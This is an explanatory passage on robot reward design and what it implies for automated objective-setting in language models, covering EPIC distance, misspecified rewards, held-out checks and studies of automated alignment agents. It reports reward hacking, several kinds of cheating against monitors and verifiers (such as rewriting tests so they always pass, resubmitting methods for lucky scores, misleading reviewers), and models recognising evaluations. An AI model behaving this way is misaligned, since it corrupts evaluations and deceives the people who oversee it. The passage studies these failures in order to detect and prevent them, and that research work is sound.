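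Gleave and colleagues wanted to evaluate rewards without training policies, because a trained policy can hide errors in the reward. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. A trained robot will still choose A, so the reward will look correct until something blocks A and the robot chooses C instead of B.

### Five rounds of revision and the reference reward

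*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's reference reward. It ran ten searches per task with each of four methods, on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four simple simulated bodies from Gym MuJoCo. One method, Gran Turismo, was designed for the racing game of the same name and has language models choose between pairs of policies.

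| Measure | Meta-World | Gym MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Distance of machine-written rewards | About 0.2 (Gran Turismo about 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Change over five rounds | Slight rise for every method, at most 0.06 | Eureka +0.06, RDA +0.08, Gran Turismo flat, CARD −0.10 |
| Correlation between distance and rank by benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, so the rewards were close to the reference from the start. Revision didn't bring them closer. The distance clearly fell in one of the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and clearly rose in ten. On the MuJoCo tasks, only CARD moved towards the reference, mostly on two tasks where its first rewards had been little better than random.

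The distance also did not predict which rewards worked. Its correlations with benchmark rank were close to zero, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The search improved the policies without recovering the reference reward.

The EPIC analysis does not prove that the faults remained, because the reference is only one of many rewards that can train good behaviour on the same task. The reference is also not the same as the designer's intention. HumanoidBench's reference rewards for walking and crawling give high scores to robots that do neither, so a search that moved away from one of them might be moving towards what people want. The analysis didn't include HumanoidBench, and nobody has established how easily a policy could game the reference rewards that it did include.

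A small distance also doesn't show that a reward is safe, because the distance depends on which transitions the researchers sample. They took theirs from competent policies, such as scripted controllers that do the task properly, and these policies never enter the situations where exploits happen.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. In their task, a point has to travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near a second location, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares the two rewards on three samples of transitions.

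| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward |
|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 |

Policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward itself. Mirage looked perfect on the expert's transitions. Mixing in random actions exposed the fault because the expert often got around the wall, and the random actions then carried it off course, near the second location.

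For a robot reward, a better sample would contain transitions from every policy the search has trained, including those that behaved suspiciously. If one policy hovered and another threw the package, the comparison would cover both behaviours. It would still miss any exploit that no policy had found.

A related check during the development of ERA-U had the same weakness. Before training began on a reward, a program tested whether the reward scored Meta-World's scripted expert higher than a random policy. It rejected none of roughly 600 rewards. A policy that games its reward resembles neither the expert nor random motion, so a reward can easily pass this test and still score an exploit higher than the expert.

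Gleave and colleagues did prove that a small distance limits the damage, under certain conditions. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D(R_A, R_B)$$

The left side is how much reward $R_A$ is lost by training on $R_B$ instead. On the right, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward on the sampled transitions, and $K$ is large when the sample covers the two policies' behaviour poorly. Each policy's total reward is at most $K\lVert R_A\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the loss is at most twice that. The bound therefore adds information only when the distance is below 1/8. The average distances in the study were all about 0.2 or more. If $\pi_B$ is an exploit that produces transitions missing from the sample, no finite $K$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

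*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on transitions unlike those they were trained on, and that EPIC evaluates them on such transitions. Reward code has no training data, but it can have a similar problem. The random next state $S'$ in the standard form may put the arm across the room from where it was a step earlier, and a reward that estimates speed from the change in position would then return a huge number.

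### Faults that appear with a stronger learner

A flawed reward can also pass every round of a search because the learner isn't yet good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents of increasing ability on nine flawed rewards. They used traffic control, a simulated epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game, but no robot tasks.

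In the traffic setting, the agent controls a car that must merge onto a highway. The true reward includes short commutes for everyone, while the flawed one rewards high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

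True reward fell as ability rose for five of the nine flawed rewards. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases (the exception was the traffic example, where the correlation was negative), so a good correlation on ordinary behaviour didn't prevent the exploit. The other four flawed rewards caused no such drop, so a stronger learner doesn't always find an exploit.

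More training can have the same effect as a larger network. In the video game, where the flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Reward searches tend to use modest training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained its robot-arm policies with a basic algorithm for a million steps, because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but an engineer who trains a final policy on the winning reward for much longer could get an exploit that never appeared during the search. Retraining the winner with ten times the steps and a larger network, then scoring it again, would take little compute compared with a search of 40 training runs.

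Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. Across settings, three detectors had AUROCs between 45% and 89%, where 50% is chance, and each fell below 60% in at least one setting. Using this method on robots would add a difficulty, because a good reward search is supposed to produce policies unlike the trusted one.

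Work on language models supports the general pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to objectives that compress what people want, to strong optimisation, and to evaluators and policies that adapt to each other. A robot search with a fixed success check has the first two causes, and a method like RDA, which rewrites its subtasks, may add the third. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its output and another scored it. The scores could keep rising while the true quality fell, even though neither model's weights changed. Reward revision has the same structure, except that trained policies and a fitness function replace the scoring model.

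### An experiment to tell repair from concealment

The published comparisons mostly report how the score changes from round to round. To find out what happens to a fault, researchers would have to track it during the search with measurements that the search doesn't use. A suitable experiment would be to run an ordinary revision loop, save the winning policy from every round, and later run four tests on each one.

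A held-out check is a second success check for the task, written independently and hidden from both the reward writer and the search. For the package task, it might require the humanoid to touch the package for most of the package's journey.

Raters watch the clips in random order without knowing the reward, round, method or score, and they describe what the robot did before they rate it. A description is more useful than a number here because it can show that one fault has replaced another.

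The simulator records every joint torque and contact force at every step. The analysis should use peaks as well as averages.

The researchers move the objects, change friction and mass, shorten the simulator's time step, and run the policy in a second physics engine.

| Measurement over the rounds | Fault repaired | Replaced by another exploit | Made less visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used by the search | Rises | Rises | Rises |
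| Held-out check | Rises | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Raters' descriptions | Fault disappears | A different fault appears | Fault goes unmentioned |
| Peak force and torque | Within limits | Depends on the new exploit | Still too high, or higher |
| Perturbed scenes | Success holds | Often drops | Often drops |

When a revision only hides a fault, the raters' scores improve while the logs or the held-out check stay as bad as before. Few faults will show every sign in a column. For example, throwing a package may not take unusual torque, and a policy that exploits a gap in the original success check may keep working under every change of friction.

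The experiment also needs three comparison groups. The first would consist of the same number of rewards written in a single round without feedback, with the best one selected, to separate the effect of revision from that of selection. The second would use a deliberately broken success check, such as one that passes a robot hovering near its target. If the four tests miss that exploit, their failure to find others is not evidence that there are none. The third would use the held-out check as the search score, to show whether the loop can repair the fault when the score penalises it.

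Ten searches per group, the usual number in the Bird's-Eye comparison, would be too few. If the fault survived in five of ten searches under one method and two of ten under another, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Detecting a true difference between 50% and 20% takes roughly 40 searches per group. At the rates in that comparison, 80 searches on the patient-care tasks would take about 600 hours on one graphics processor, which is manageable.

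Readers would need more than success rates to interpret the result. Li and colleagues list five quantities that separate progress from regression but are rarely published: the cost, the variance between runs, whether the agent could see the judge, how often the judge was wrong, and how well results in simulation carry over to the real robot. The four tests supply some of these, but all of them run in simulation, so they would miss a fault caused by physics that both engines lack. A few hardware trials of each round's policy, under force limits, would help catch such faults.

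The held-out measurements stay independent only while nobody selects on them. If the researchers change the loop to improve its held-out results, they will need new measurements for the next test, because the old ones have become part of the score.

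## What robot reward design suggests about automating objectives for advanced AI

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model is the policy, each action adds a piece of text, and the reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* divides the sources of reward into three groups: reward models that learn from comparisons between answers, rules that a program can check (such as whether code passes its tests), and language models that grade answers directly.

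Language models already write part of these objectives. They can supply the comparisons, and one group of developers took them from an earlier version of the model they were training. Other researchers extract a grading rubric from one model and have a second model check answers against it.

A reward search for robots is a smaller version of having models write objectives for more capable models. Its results are easier to measure, because the simulator records where every object ended up and researchers can compare a high score with what the robot did. Robot experiments might therefore give early warning of problems at the larger scale.

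Results from robot reward design apply to advanced AI only to the extent that their causes are present in both settings. Robot experiments can show that a mechanism exists, for example that a wide search over a flawed score can return an exploit, but their failure rates don't predict how often it will occur with a different learner, judge and task.

### Reasons for optimism

Eureka's search matched or beat expert rewards on most of its benchmark tasks, and a small search over the procedure produced ERA-U, which beat the method that search started from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* likens these results to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods that scale with computing power tend to outperform methods built on human intuition. Several of the researchers' intuitions were wrong. For example, they expected that writing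 many candidate rewards in early rounds and few in later ones would help, but with 80 candidates in total this changed task success by at most 0.02 on average. If people are poor at guessing what improves an objective, automated experiments may be a better way to find out, and this reasoning isn't specific to robots.

Another advantage of reward code is that people can read it. Reading the code revealed the reversed chair rewards in RoboGen, although finding a hovering exploit requires adding up the reward over an episode. A rubric for a language model is even easier to read because it is in plain words, but its effect depends on how the judge model applies each rule to each answer, which the rubric doesn't show. The robot evidence on readable objectives therefore applies to checks written in code and only weakly to rubrics.

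People can also correct an objective in ordinary words, as when a viewer's comments changed how a simulated humanoid ran. Such comments help only if the person can tell good work from bad. Almost anyone knows what running looks like, but judging a language model's long proof or large change to a program is much harder.

### Will stronger designers widen the gap?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also hypothesizes that language models that design rewards are "aggressive reward seekers", and that as search methods get stronger, the gap between a robot's score and how natural its behaviour looks will widen, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The reason it gives is that task descriptions usually specify what to achieve but not how.

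The experiments fit this hypothesis but don't test it. The two new methods had the highest scores overall, but raters didn't find their behaviour consistently natural on the humanoid and patient-care tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, so the comparison can't show how a stronger reward designer would change the results.

However, a stronger model also knows more about what people leave unsaid. GPT-4 used such knowledge in DrEureka when it narrowed the ranges for friction and gravity. A stronger model should write more rewards that respect unstated wishes, but it may also write more that lead to exploits. The score determines which rewards are kept, so its quality probably matters more than the model's strength. A direct test would have models of different strengths write rewards for the same tasks, then compare the scores with ratings from people who don't know which model wrote each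 reward or how it scored.

The researchers' warning about judges has firmer support because it comes from a failure in their own study. A vision-language model scored clips in which the camera view hid the outcome it was judging. The problem was discovered only when people looked at the clips, and the researchers then rendered them again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. They conclude that nobody should accept an automated change as an improvement merely because it satisfies an evaluator with flawed inputs or judgments.

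Human review has limits too. The two raters in the study stated how confident they were in each rating. Their completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.19 when confidence was high, 0.32 when it was medium and 0.27 when it was low. Rechecking only the low-confidence ratings would have missed the medium-confidence ones, which had the largest average error. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the benchmark scores are imperfect, so this is weak evidence.

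### Agents that design training for other models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, one at a time, in small open models. The faults included deception, compliance with harmful requests, reward hacking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). A few months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

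In Chen and colleagues' system, five agents work on each fault in parallel. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research, designs a training method with its own data, and writes a short paper before it sees any result. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data. The method then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the result. The agents share their findings and continue for up to 48 hours. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data, the objective mattered more.

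For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this quantity over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore can't make up for failing one benchmark by excelling at another, as a robot often can when its reward is a weighted sum of terms. The evaluation also disqualifies methods that clearly make the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

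Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per fault from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then ran the final test with Petri, a program that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods did better under Petri for almost every fault and conversation length, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, which matters for robot reward searches because most of them select on a single score.

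The agents also outperformed people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

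Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% includes only cheating that a model found by reading the agents' records, and Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

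In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### Tasks with and without a known answer

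In robot simulation, a disputed success can usually be settled by measuring something. Such measurements allowed audits of RoboTwin and other benchmarks to find and repair faulty success checks. The robot evidence about faulty checks transfers well to language-model tasks where a program can also check the result, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against its tests. Chen and colleagues relied on public benchmarks and automated audits for their ten faults, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

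*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about that harder kind of research. It considers a plan in which AI agents help to align their more capable successors, and argues that the plan could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, so that developers wrongly believe the next model is aligned. It argues that alignment research is open to this because it involves important fuzzy tasks, many of them hard to supervise. The paper sets aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the work, and the possibility that people and agents find no solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

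Robot experiments can't show how common such errors would be, because researchers can usually find out what a robot did. But some faults survive several rounds of reward revision even where exact measurement is possible, as with the humanoid that kept throwing its package. It would be surprising if such faults were easier to remove where nobody can measure the outcome. Even this more limited inference is weak, because developers of a large model can do far more checking than a team that builds a robot benchmark.

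### What a trial costs

One trial can take about the same amount of compute in both settings. The humanoid searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used about 2,200 processor-hours to train roughly 3,700 policies, or about 35 minutes each. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had about 30 minutes per method on the same type of processor. Proposals are also cheap, since an agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Li and colleagues argue that agents that write programs for the physical world are increasingly limited by a lack of trustworthy evidence about what their programs do.

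The lessons about selection from robot searches, including that wider searches are more likely to pick an exploit, therefore apply to short fine-tuning runs. They apply poorly to training runs that last weeks, since no developer is likely to run 40 of those and keep the best. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would slow every test. With fewer trials, selection has fewer chances to pick an exploit, but developers also have fewer chances to notice a fault, and each long run gives the learner more time to find one.

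Trials on real robots carry a further cost. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, point out that some physical outcomes are irreversible and that the risk adds up over rounds. If $V_k$ is an accident in round $k$ and its probability is at most $\delta_k$, then

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{K} V_k\Big) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k$$

Limiting the risk of an accident to 1% per round guarantees only that the risk over 50 rounds is at most 50%. Developers can delete a badly trained language model and start again if it couldn't affect anything outside its test environment.

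### Can a judge see the failure?

A video can show that a humanoid is hopping backwards, but not how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm. Even a complete record of a language model's work may mislead a judge who doesn't understand what the work was for. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 records of coding agents at work, 249 of them free of reward hacking. In one record, the agent met a speed requirement by changing the time limit instead of making the program faster. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, and three software engineers rejected about a fifth of those they reviewed.

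The best of the six language models tested, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% when it judged each record alone. The score averages one measure for identifying hacks and one for identifying honest work. On an evenly split set, guessing would score about 50%, so judging records one at a time may have been no better than guessing. When the model could compare several records, its score rose to 63%. Models had more trouble recognising hacks by the meaning of the work than by the form of the code, while people did well on both. The models date from January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

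This result agrees with the robot evidence, in which judges did poorly on assembly tasks and on cases involving the wrong drawer. In both settings, judges do worst when a failure looks like a normal success. This will probably remain true for more capable systems, even as error rates fall.

Deshpande and colleagues also found that detection improved when a group contained more honest records. A reward search could use this by having the judge compare all of a round's policies side by side. The benefit would shrink as an exploit spread during training, because fewer honest attempts would remain for comparison.

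### Recognising a test

A policy that learned only to map sensor readings to motor commands has no information about who is testing it or why. If researchers run it in the same scenes and score it with a hidden success check, it will act as it did in training, which is partly why hidden checks are useful for robots.

Hiding the scoring code isn't enough, because a language model may infer from the wording of a prompt that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being evaluated. Their goals for future research include evaluations that a model can't easily recognise.

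Audits can miss serious problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its testing before release had not warned it of misalignment of that severity. The models may have recognised that they were being tested, or the audits may have left out the situations that provoke the behaviour. Anthropic has since added such situations, including a security exercise with a faulty setup and no permissible solution.

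The robot evidence doesn't transfer on this point, because a policy that sees only joint angles can't reason about fooling a verifier. The exception is when a language model controls the robot directly, as when Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get an uncut fish past the verifier.

### One model as designer and judge

In the RDA and ERA-U searches, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards and also judged the resulting behaviour, so a single misreading of a task could affect both the rewards and the judgments. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was used for the agents and for the monitors that reviewed their code and confirmed cases of cheating. Separate benchmarks decided which methods won, which reduces the risk, although a language model also grades the answers in some of them.

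The robot studies' evidence about shared errors applies to advanced AI more directly than their other findings, because the same kind of model fills both roles in both settings. Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the two learned judges on the drawer task did not.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish a verifier from an independent evaluator. The verifier is part of the improvement procedure, selects which changes to keep, and can itself change. The evaluator is outside the procedure, which can't read it, train on it or modify it. Without an independent evaluator, a verifier that judged its own revisions could come to meet its own standard without getting better. Eureka lacks this separation because it uses the same fitness function to select rewards and to grade them.

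Even a protected evaluator loses its independence if people repeatedly use its results to choose among candidates. Suppose 100 equally good methods each take a test whose score has a random error of 2 points. The best of the 100 will typically score about 5 points above its true value, even though no method had access to the test. This applies to both robots and language models because the effect depends only on the selection. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using Petri only at the end, after the hidden benchmark had helped them choose the method.

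### Exploits that spread

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models to solve programming problems and deliberately let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own code still failed the new ones. After about ten training steps they turned to solving the problems, but solved few. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed.

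How much reward the models could earn honestly had a large effect on cheating. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to rewriting the tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to cheating sooner. The same mechanism should operate in a robot search on an impossible task. Wu and Tang describe their set-up as a controlled test and don't present it as typical of how companies train models.

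The consequences of an exploit differ between robot policies and language models. A robot policy that learns to hop backwards usually has one task, and the next task starts with a new policy. Wu and Tang cite earlier studies in which language models' reward hacking spread to other prompts and evaluations and escalated into broader misbehaviour, including deception. The closest robot parallel is a shared library of notes, like the one that advised against picking up the broom. The robot evidence on the consequences of an exploit therefore doesn't transfer to general-purpose models, and it probably understates the harm that one undetected exploit could do in them.

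Language models can also be checked for cheating through their internal activity, which the robot studies didn't do. Wu and Tang compared a model's activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking a shortcut, and extracted a direction representing the difference. Activity along this direction separated attempts that rewrote the tests from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for stylistic features such as formality scored between 0.51 and 0.57. They then reduced the training signal for attempts with high activity along the shortcut direction. The study covered one kind of cheating in two small models, so it's unclear how well the method would work on subtler hacks.

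### Has a robot improved the way it improves?

Concern about automated objective design often rests on the idea that it will compound, as each generation of models writes better or worse objectives for the next. Zhou and colleagues set out levels for judging whether a robot system does anything like this.

| Level | What the system changes and keeps without human help | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
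| L0 | Nothing | None |
| L1 | How it performs tasks | The same task |
| L2 | Also how it improves | The same task |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4, with independent evidence that each revised procedure improves the robot more than the previous one | Other tasks |

To reach L5, a system has to pass a controlled comparison of its old and revised improvement procedures. Both start from the same robot and experience and get equal budgets, and a protected evaluator scores the robots each produces. Zhou and colleagues find no robot work that has demonstrated this. Eureka improves a separate reward for each of its 29 tasks and tests each policy on the task it was trained for, so its gains don't extend to other tasks. A second survey from the same month, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), also discusses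 what evidence would show that improvements build on one another.

The search that produced ERA-U comes close to passing part of this test. It changed the procedure for designing rewards, and the new procedure beat the old one on tasks not used in its development, with equal numbers of trained policies. But the search happened only once, and people directed it and judged which changes to build on, while coding agents helped propose hypotheses and design experiments. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied don't pass the test either, because they improved other models while their own procedure stayed the same. Robot research therefore offers no evidence yet on whether errors in machine-written objectives would grow or shrink over many generations.
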